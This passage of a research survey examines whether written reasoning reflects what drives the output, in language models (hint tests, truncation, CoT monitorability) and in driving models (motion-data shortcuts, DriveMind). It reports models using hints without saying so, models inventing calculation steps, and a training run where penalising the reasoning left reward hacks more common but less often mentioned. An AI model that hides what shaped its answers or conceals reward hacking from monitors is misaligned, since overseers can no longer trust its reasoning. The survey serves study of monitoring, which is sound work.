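4. Count how often the written reasoning for these answers mentions the hint's influence.

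The result is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted option on 200 of them after the hint is added. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 68 of those 200 cases, the result is 68/200, or 34%.

Some of these answers would have switched without the hint, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose another 60 answers switched to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is 30 per option, so we would expect about 30 chance switches to the hinted option too. The hint then accounts for 170 switches, and the corrected rate is 68/170, or 40%.

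This correction assumes that a chance switch is equally likely to land on any option. A model that has ruled out two options will guess between the other two, so the correction can be too small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how large the problem can be in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a hint at the right answer, all 16 might have looked like cases of the model using the hint without mentioning it.

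Newer versions of the test avoid most of this. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to a wrong answer, keeps only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and leaves the answers open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option was in the same position in every example in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead argued for the wrong answer.

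In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. He used the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. One kind, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed few answers. The other five gave these rates:

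| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Reasoning mentioned the hint's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | tags in the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | the automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

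The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. Model size made little difference.

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the increase is weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his criterion for a mention was broader, and that the model may have changed between the tests.

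The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging the hint. For the rates in the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. When Young instead accepted any text with telltale words such as "professor", and used a panel of models only for the remaining cases, the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9%, the second lowest of the hints, to 97.3%, the highest. A model may note what the professor believes and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis. The word search counts this as a mention, but the judging model may not.

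A model with a high rate can also still mislead readers often, because the rate doesn't measure how often hints change answers. Hints changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Qwen's reasoning mentioned the hint in far more of these cases (68.3% against 39.7%), but for both models, roughly 14% of all hinted questions ended in a switch that the reasoning didn't explain.

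People who see only the final response are even less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final response in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Unlike the hint test, which changes the question, a second kind of test changes the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gave the same answer from the first sentence alone as from the full reasoning, it probably didn't need the other sentences to reach that answer.

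The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One question asked what share of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 0.3 times 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model continued from there, got 6%, found that this was not among the options and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model's answer depended on its written reasoning.

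The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
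| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer the school science questions without reasoning, and the reasoning it wrote had little effect on those answers. It had a large effect on the answers to the algebra problems. Reasoning can also affect answers without improving them. Changing the written reasoning changed answers on the logic questions, where reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and on HellaSwag, where reasoning lowered accuracy.

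Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning came from its content and not just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could solve more of the questions without it.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A hint can change a model's answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats only the second route as faithful reasoning.

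Suppose a question asks which of four cities is the largest, and a model that first chose A switches to C when given a hint. It writes that C has grown quickly and has many suburbs, so it is the largest. If we delete only this text and the model goes back to A, the answer depended on the text. The hint changed the answer by leading the model to write a one-sided argument, and someone who read only the argument would not know about the hint.

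| What happened | Does the reasoning mention the hint? | Does the answer change when we delete the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer directly | no | no |
| The hint led to a one-sided argument, which changed the answer | no | yes |
| The model mentioned the hint, but would have chosen the hinted answer without writing anything | yes | no |

The hint test and the deletion test give different results in the last two rows. Neither result is wrong, because the hint test checks whether the text reports a particular cause of the answer, while the deletion test checks whether the text is itself a cause.

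The disagreement also occurs in practice. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small language models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots. For one model, with a professor's opinion as the hint, this changed the answer in about 20–40% of cases. For the other two, it generally did so in less than 20%. Most of the reasoning that omitted the hint in this experiment therefore had little effect on the answer, but a substantial minority did matter. A later version of the paper extends the comparison to models trained to reason.

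### Whether silence makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. No readable explanation describes the whole computation, and reasoning that leaves out the hint may still correctly describe other things that affected the answer.

To support this, they sampled many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and *k* was 16, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with *k* as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chance rises with *k* for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 texts would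 do so 89% of the time, but someone reading only one text would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For two less conspicuous hints, the chance hardly rose with *k*.

METR makes a different objection, that the usual hints are too easy. When a hint states the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down. If the model had to work out the answer from a complicated clue, it would need its reasoning as a scratchpad, and the work should be visible there.

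METR tested this with maths problems that each model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues gave the answer outright, and others hid it in a calculation or a riddle. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to decode them without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode this way, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

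This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model wrote out the whole calculation, even though it invented the dream. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. Their written reasoning showed how they calculated the answer, but not always where they got the numbers.

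The written reasoning still helped detect when a model had used a clue. METR gave another language model the maths problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common clue use is. If 100 answers in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

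METR also had to give the models unusual instructions to make them use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR expects models to leave simple influences unmentioned, such as a preference for one group when rating job applications. Braking for a pedestrian may be just as simple, and researchers have applied similar tests to the reasons that driving models write.

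The range of tasks that need written reasoning may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some changes in network design improve what models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava, arguing that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In one of their examples, a model gets a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4, and it invents a calculation that ends in 4. In another, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer from the model's,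 so these explanations contain false steps as well as omissions.

Barez and colleagues also estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems. The autonomous-systems group is small, and the count doesn't show that the explanations in those papers were wrong, but it does show that many researchers make this claim in a field where a mistake can be dangerous. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who trusted that reasoning would look for the fault in the wrong place.

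The dispute arises partly because people use the reasoning for different purposes. Incomplete reasoning can help them monitor a model for complicated misbehaviour, as long as enough of the plan is visible, but they can't rely on it to find which input caused a particular answer, because that input may be missing. Even METR warns against taking the reasoning at face value.

### Penalising what a model writes

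Developers could try to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding text that looks right or penalising text that looks wrong, but the model might learn to change the text without changing its behaviour.

Suppose a model earns 1 point in training if its program passes a set of tests, and loses 0.5 points if its reasoning mentions cheating on them. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and cheating always passes.

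| Behaviour | Average points |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Training will favour cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning. If the penalty applied to the cheating itself, both kinds would earn 0.5 points and the honest attempt would earn the most. But that requires detecting cheating without reading the reasoning.

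Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a real case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

During the run, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11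 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording, although there were only two runs.

Models can also leave reward hacks out of their reasoning when training does not penalise the reasoning text. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded only the final answer, so it did not encourage the models to mention the hint.

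Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to score well on the hint test may teach them to mention hints without making their reasoning reflect what decided the answer. Such a model might mention the professor's opinion every time, even when the opinion had no effect. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes.

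## Driving models that plan from their own past motion

A professor's opinion in the prompt can change a language model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The car's recent motion can act as a similar hint for a model that learns to drive from recordings. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the model can often predict the recorded action without using any information about the road.

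### Why more information can make a policy drive worse

Many driving systems learn by imitation. Engineers record what human drivers saw and did, then train a policy, a rule that chooses an action from observations, to predict the recorded action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this goes wrong with two imagined policies. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. The second sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The first policy can predict the recorded braking accurately from the light alone, but it fails on the road because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking. The second policy drives well despite having less information, because without the light it has to respond to what the driver braked for, such as a pedestrian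 in the road.

A recording of driving can favour the wrong rule. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 10, and the recorder stores the driver's action ten times a second, 400 times in all. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it scores 99.75%. A rule that uses the traffic light but misreads it 1% of the time scores 99%. Training on this recording favours the first rule, even though a car that followed it would never leave the light.

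*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the first rule a copycat. The paper suggests that the problem arises when the expert's actions change little from moment to moment and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. Hiding the speedometer may not prevent this. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), policies commonly recover past actions from a series of images even when they don't receive those actions as input.

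Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal a copycat policy, because the previous action in them is still the human driver's. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so a mistake becomes part of the input to its next decision.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard light thought experiment in two simple control tasks and three video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. The policy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the one trained without it, but it earned fewer points when it played.

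Dequan Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than the policy without them, but it drove only about half as far, had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) confirmed the problem in a more realistic simulator. In the training data, stopped cars nearly always stay stopped from one moment to the next, and the policies learned to stay stopped too.

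### Finding the inputs that matter

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out which inputs the expert's actions depended on. Each of *n* inputs may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Three inputs give eight sets, but 30 give more than a billion, far too many to train a separate policy for each. They therefore train one network to cover them all:

action = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

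Here *X* is the list of inputs, and *G* is a mask, a list of ones and zeros of the same length. Multiplying them item by item hides every input whose mask value is 0. The network also receives the mask, because otherwise it could not tell a hidden input from one whose real value is zero. The masks are random during training.

The recordings can't show which mask is right, so the researchers intervene. They let the policy act with different masks, record how well it does each time, and fit a simple model of how much each input helps or hurts. Alternatively, they find the situations where different masks lead to the most different actions and ask an expert what to do there.

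In the two control tasks, the first method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But the method needs inputs that each describe a separate thing, and mixing the inputs made the results worse in one of the control tasks. Asking an expert did not work in the video games. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge they validated the remedy only in fairly simple, artificial settings. Using it on a real car would also require a good simulator, because trying out masks in traffic is unsafe.

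Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute this diagnosis. In the tasks that de Haan and colleagues studied, the policy could observe every relevant variable, so no hidden common cause was distorting the data. Plain imitation would learn the right rule if it had unlimited recordings of every kind of situation and a network capable of the expert's behaviour. The traffic-light example fits this argument, since a rule that always read the light correctly would score 100% and beat the copycat. The copycat wins only because the competing rule is imperfect and the copycat is wrong at just one moment in the recording.

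On this view, mistakes accumulate because the policy's own actions change the situations it meets. If a policy errs with probability *ε* at each of *T* steps, the number of mistakes can grow as *T*²*ε*, because one error leads to unfamiliar situations and further errors. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per drive. If an expert could keep correcting the policy in the situations it meets, the bound would be proportional to *Tε*, or 0.1. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to correct for the change in situations, without asking the expert again.

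The two diagnoses lead to different remedies, but under both, the policy relies on a cue that stops working once the policy is in control. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent examples from driving and robotics and concludes that the problem, under either name, remains unsolved. Each case has so far needed its own fix or costly help from an expert. The paper also describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data doesn't always solve the problem.

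### A planner without cameras on nuScenes

nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and for years it was the usual open-loop test for planners. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on it that used no cameras or other sensors facing the road. Its whole input was 21 numbers, which gave the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity, its acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

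With the past path alone, the network's average displacement error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35, and the command to 0.29. VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison, had an error of 0.37 but a slightly lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%). That difference came from only two or three of 4,819 samples.

The command was "turn left" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, so it revealed part of the path that the network had to predict. The camera-based planners in the comparison used commands too, so this doesn't explain why the blind network did about as well as they did. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and use it only to show that the test was too easy.

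Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment but left out the past path because a human driver had produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only velocity, acceleration, turning rate and the command. They compared it with VAD and UniAD, another camera-based planner, and added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

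| Planner | Uses cameras | Motion data in the planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

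This is largely because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so a planner that continues the current motion will usually be nearly right.

Li and colleagues then changed the inputs of the trained VAD. Replacing all the camera images with blank ones raised its average error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although the model could no longer detect any objects. Halving the reported speed raised the error to 3.19 metres, and setting the speed to zero raised it to 6.16 metres. The second error is about twice the first, as we would expect if the planned distance were proportional to the reported speed.

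The result with blank images is more informative than the result with a false speed. Any good planner needs to know the car's speed, so a false reading should disturb its plan, but only a planner that depends on the road should do much worse without a view of it. Blank images barely changed VAD's average error, though they raised its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and its rate of crossing the road edge from 2.47% to 3.71%. The cameras also mattered more in turns. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but its average error over the whole test rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so the planner that handled them better got a worse standard score.

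Researchers now treat the nuScenes benchmark more carefully. *MOVER* (2026) reports its main result for a planner that gets no direct reading of the car's motion, because such readings can dominate the scores. That planner does better than one of its predecessors that had the reading, although some motion data still reaches the part of the network that represents the scene.

Motion data can help a planner as well as harm it. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a larger benchmark of recorded driving. Adding the car's motion state lowered the score of an imitation-trained transformer from 61.25 to 54.76. The same addition raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which learned from the results of its own actions in simulation, from 78.79 to 90.38. This fits both diagnoses of the copycat problem, since a planner that repeated its own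 mistakes would lose reward during training.

### DriveMind and its written reasons

Newer driving models include vision-language-action models (driving VLAs), single networks that take camera images and text and produce both text and a trajectory. One might output text saying that a pedestrian is crossing and the car should slow down, along with a trajectory that slows it down. Many developers present this text as the reason for the trajectory. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trajectory depends on the text or on the motion data that earlier planners had mostly relied on.

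Song and colleagues first built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings. It covers 61 kinds of scene, each sampled in proportion to the square root of how often it occurs. A scene type that is 100 times as common as another therefore gets only ten times as many samples, which keeps simple driving from crowding out the rest. They class 33.9% of the samples as hard, such as turns and crowded crossings, and 26.9% as simple, such as waiting in traffic.

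Each sample contains images from eight cameras and text giving the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a navigation point further along the route. The model must write an analysis of the scene, state a driving decision, and give the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote much of the analysis and all the decisions that the models learned to imitate. It received the images and correct data about lanes, traffic lights and nearby objects, and commented on each in turn. For the decision, it also received the path that the human driver then took. Its instructions were to explain the decision in terms of the present situation, keep a predictive tone and never mention the known future.

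GPT-4.1 wrote the resulting text to fit an outcome it already had, though the text reads like a forecast. Reviewers with driving experience checked about 5,000 samples for accuracy, logic and agreement with the recorded path, and sent back only two. This is good evidence that the reasons are plausible and describe the scene correctly, but no evidence that the drivers acted for those reasons. A model trained on such text learns to write a sensible justification for a path, and it can learn the path itself from other data in the prompt.

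### Training without images, reasons or motion data

Song and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each with some information removed. They tested the versions on 14 types of scene from nuPlan, sampling 200 of each. The open-loop score, out of 100, measures how well the planned path and heading match the human driver's. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The table gives the results for three-second plans.

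| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
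| Images and reasoning, but no past or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
| Images and reasoning, but no motion or navigation data | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

The model with neither images nor reasoning did as well as the full model. Removing the motion and navigation data lowered the score by 38 points, and nearly all of that drop came from the motion data. The full model had slightly fewer collisions than the version without images or reasoning, but those inputs were probably not the reason, because with a second model, LLaVA-1.6, the version without them had fewer collisions (2.09% against 3.05%). OmniDrive's developers had used counterfactual questions in training to reduce its dependence on motion data, but its score also fell, from 92.96 to 57.32, without the motion and navigation data.

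Training the reasoning and the planning in two separate stages gave much the same pattern, as did adding reinforcement learning, which left the full model at 92.25. Song and colleagues had considered reinforcement learning the most promising way to connect the text to the plan. But 90% of the reward was for accurate positions and speeds, and the other 10% was for correctly formatted text, so a plan that ignored the text could earn the full reward. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, gives a similar explanation. Going straight from the inputs to a path is easier than writing reasons and then following them, so a model rewarded only for the path tends to skip its own reasoning.

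From these results, Song and colleagues hypothesize that current training produces plans that depend mostly on motion and navigation data, and that the written reasoning is a by-product that does not cause the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

The retraining results alone don't establish this, because they show only that motion data is enough for a good score. A model that also has images and reasoning might still use them. Song and colleagues don't report a version that lacks all three of motion data, navigation data and reasoning. Comparing that version with the last row of the table would show whether reasoning helps once the shortcut is gone.

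### Replacing the decision in a trained model

To test what the full model used, Song and colleagues changed its inputs and its text after training. When they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, the open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.36. They also let the model write its reasoning, replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from a different scene, and had the model continue. The score was 92.39. If the path had followed the stated decision closely, many plans should have become badly wrong.

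The open-loop score is too coarse to show that the plans stayed the same, however. It combines five pass-or-fail results for each scene:

score = 100 × *M* × (2*A* + 2*F* + *H* + *K*) / 6

Each letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *A* and *F* stand for the average and final distance from the human path, *H* and *K* for the average and final error in heading, and *M* for the share of moments at which the plan strays too far. A three-second plan strays too far if it is more than 6 metres from the human path at any point, and a scene fails on *M* if this happens at more than 30% of moments. The limit for both *A* and *F* is 8 metres.

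A car travelling at 8 metres per second could keep its speed or brake gently, losing 1 metre per second every second. After three seconds, it would have travelled 24 metres under the first plan and 19.5 under the second. The paths are 4.5 metres apart at the end and 1.5 metres apart on average, so both plans get full marks whichever one the human driver followed. At a crossing, those 4.5 metres could be the difference between stopping in front of a pedestrian and hitting one. The unchanged score therefore rules out a path that depends closely on the stated decision, but the decision could still have a modest influence. Song and colleagues report only the scores for this test, not how far the paths moved. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) is one of several later studies that measure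 the change directly in released models.

### A false sideways speed and a mirrored past

Song and colleagues also designed two probes that test a driving model without retraining it. Both change the motion data slightly and leave the images unchanged.

The first probe adds a false sideways speed to the car's reported velocity, equal to a fraction *δ* of its forward speed *v*. If the plan simply drifted sideways at the false speed for the whole planning time *T*, its endpoint would move by *δvT*. The relative intervention degree (RID) compares the actual movement with this drift, averaged over the test scenes:

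RID = average of ‖*p* − *p′*‖ / (*δvT*)

Here *p* and *p′* are the endpoints of the plan before and after the change. An RID of 0 means the false speed does not move the endpoint, and 1 means the endpoint moves the full distance the false speed would cover. For example, at 9 metres per second with *δ* = 0.02, the false speed is 0.18 metres per second, or 0.54 metres over three seconds.

Song and colleagues ran the probe on 300 scenes with the model that had received both ordinary training and reinforcement learning.

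| False sideways speed, as a share of forward speed | Average movement of the endpoint | RID |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

The smallest change is weak evidence of a fault. Speed sensors are normally reliable, and a drift of 0.18 metres per second would be hard to detect from a few images, so a planner might reasonably rely on the sensor. The larger changes are more worrying because the plan moved about twice as far as the false speed would justify. At 10%, the endpoint moved by more than the width of a typical lane, although the images still showed the true position and direction of the road. One possible explanation is that sideways motion often marks the start of a turn in the training data, so the model planned a turn where the road had none.

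Models that described the scene better still changed their plans when given a false speed. Song and colleagues trained two more models with a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered. These models mentioned more than 70% of them on average, but a 10% error in the speed they were given still moved their endpoints by 5.77 and 4.42 metres. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model with no special training for this task, moved its endpoint by 2.55 metres, with an RID of 1.35.

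The second probe keeps the car's current speed and position but mirrors the sideways part of its past path, so a car that had been moving left seems to have been moving right. Both the model from the table and OmniDrive consistently reversed the direction of their plans. OmniDrive writes no reasoning before its plan. The other model does, and its text stayed correct in every sample that Song and colleagues inspected, giving reasons for a left turn before the plan turned right.

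This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. One change to the input made the text and the plan disagree within a single response, and a turn in the wrong direction is visible under any scoring threshold. However, the mirrored history also contradicts the images and the current velocity, a conflict that ordinary driving rarely produces. The probe shows which source the plan follows when the sources conflict, but the text may still have some influence when they agree.

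### Why the attention figures are weaker evidence

Song and colleagues also measured how the model distributed its attention while generating the plan. In the final layer, 27.0% went to the motion and navigation data, 19.4% to the written reasoning and 1.8% to the images. While the model was writing its reasoning, the images received 11.5%. They take this as a sign that the text comes from the images and the plan from the motion data.

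Kim and Canny's masking tests showed that a model can give high attention to something that doesn't affect its output. The plan could also depend on the image despite low attention to it, because earlier layers could have copied image information into the text positions.

The figures don't clearly favour the hypothesis. The reasoning's 19.4% share of attention is not small, and in the early and middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the motion and navigation data. From these numbers alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that the plan depended on the reasoning. Song and colleagues describe a high share of attention to the reasoning as a correlational link, and their interventions support the hypothesis much more strongly.

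### What a good trajectory is evidence of

Song and colleagues trained only fairly small models, with 7 billion parameters in the main experiments, and they tested GPT-4o without training it to drive. Larger trained models might make more use of what they write. Still, at least one released driving VLA shows the same imbalance. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that past motion had about 12 times as much influence as the cameras on how that model controlled speed.

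The tests also suit a planner that extrapolates. The plans cover only three seconds, and a car's current speed and direction largely determine where it will be by then. In the closed-loop simulation, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so a planner that continues as the human driver did will mostly fit in with the traffic. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that on NAVSIM, another benchmark with short tests, the car's recorded motion reveals whether the driver has already begun to brake. On the much longer closed-loop routes of Bench2Drive, removing information about moving objects and signals substantially lowered the same planner's performance. The blind model's high score may therefore reflect the design of the tests more than what driving requires.

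The same problem appears in the scenes that Song and colleagues class as hard, where the blind model scored 91.53 and the full model 91.31, while the model without motion or navigation data fell to 44.15. Song and colleagues conclude that the models rely even more on the shortcut when driving is difficult. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that many of these scenes are turns and lane changes, where a model without the navigation point can't determine which way the driver meant to go.

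In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the full model scored 90.14 and the blind model 90.81. An observer would say that either plan was giving way to the pedestrian, but the blind model had no information about a pedestrian. The driver had already responded before the test began, and the car's speed reflected that response. The speed rule from the three braking rules would do well in these scenes for the same reason.

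A good trajectory is therefore evidence that a model understood the scene only if a planner with no view of the scene would probably have done worse. On this benchmark, the blind model did slightly better, so the full model's score of 92.56 is no evidence that it used the cameras. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators and not as final evidence of driving quality, but closed-loop scores also need to be compared with a blind planner's.

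A stricter test would use pairs of scenes with the same speed, past path and destination, where a pedestrian steps out in only one. A planner that uses only motion and navigation data has to give the same path in both, so a model that brakes only when the pedestrian steps out must be using the images. Its written reason might still have no effect on the path, because the images can affect the path directly.

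## What happens when a driving model's written reasons are replaced

Researchers can test whether a written reason affects a planned path by replacing only the reason in a trained model and measuring how far the path moves. In 2026, three groups did this with driving VLAs that other teams had released. Their results conflict for one of these models, Alpamayo 1.5.

### How the text can reach the path

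Some driving VLAs never pass their text to the planner, so Manalu and colleagues left one of them, OmniDrive, out of their study. The models they tested connect text and path in three ways.

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence. The path is made of tokens from a fixed list of short movements, and the model chooses each token based on everything before it, including the written reasoning.

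At every step, ORION answers three questions by describing the scene, listing the important objects with their positions, and giving a driving decision with reasons. It then processes the images and all three answers together and condenses the result into a planning token, a list of numbers that a separate planner uses to generate the path. The answers can affect the path only through that token.

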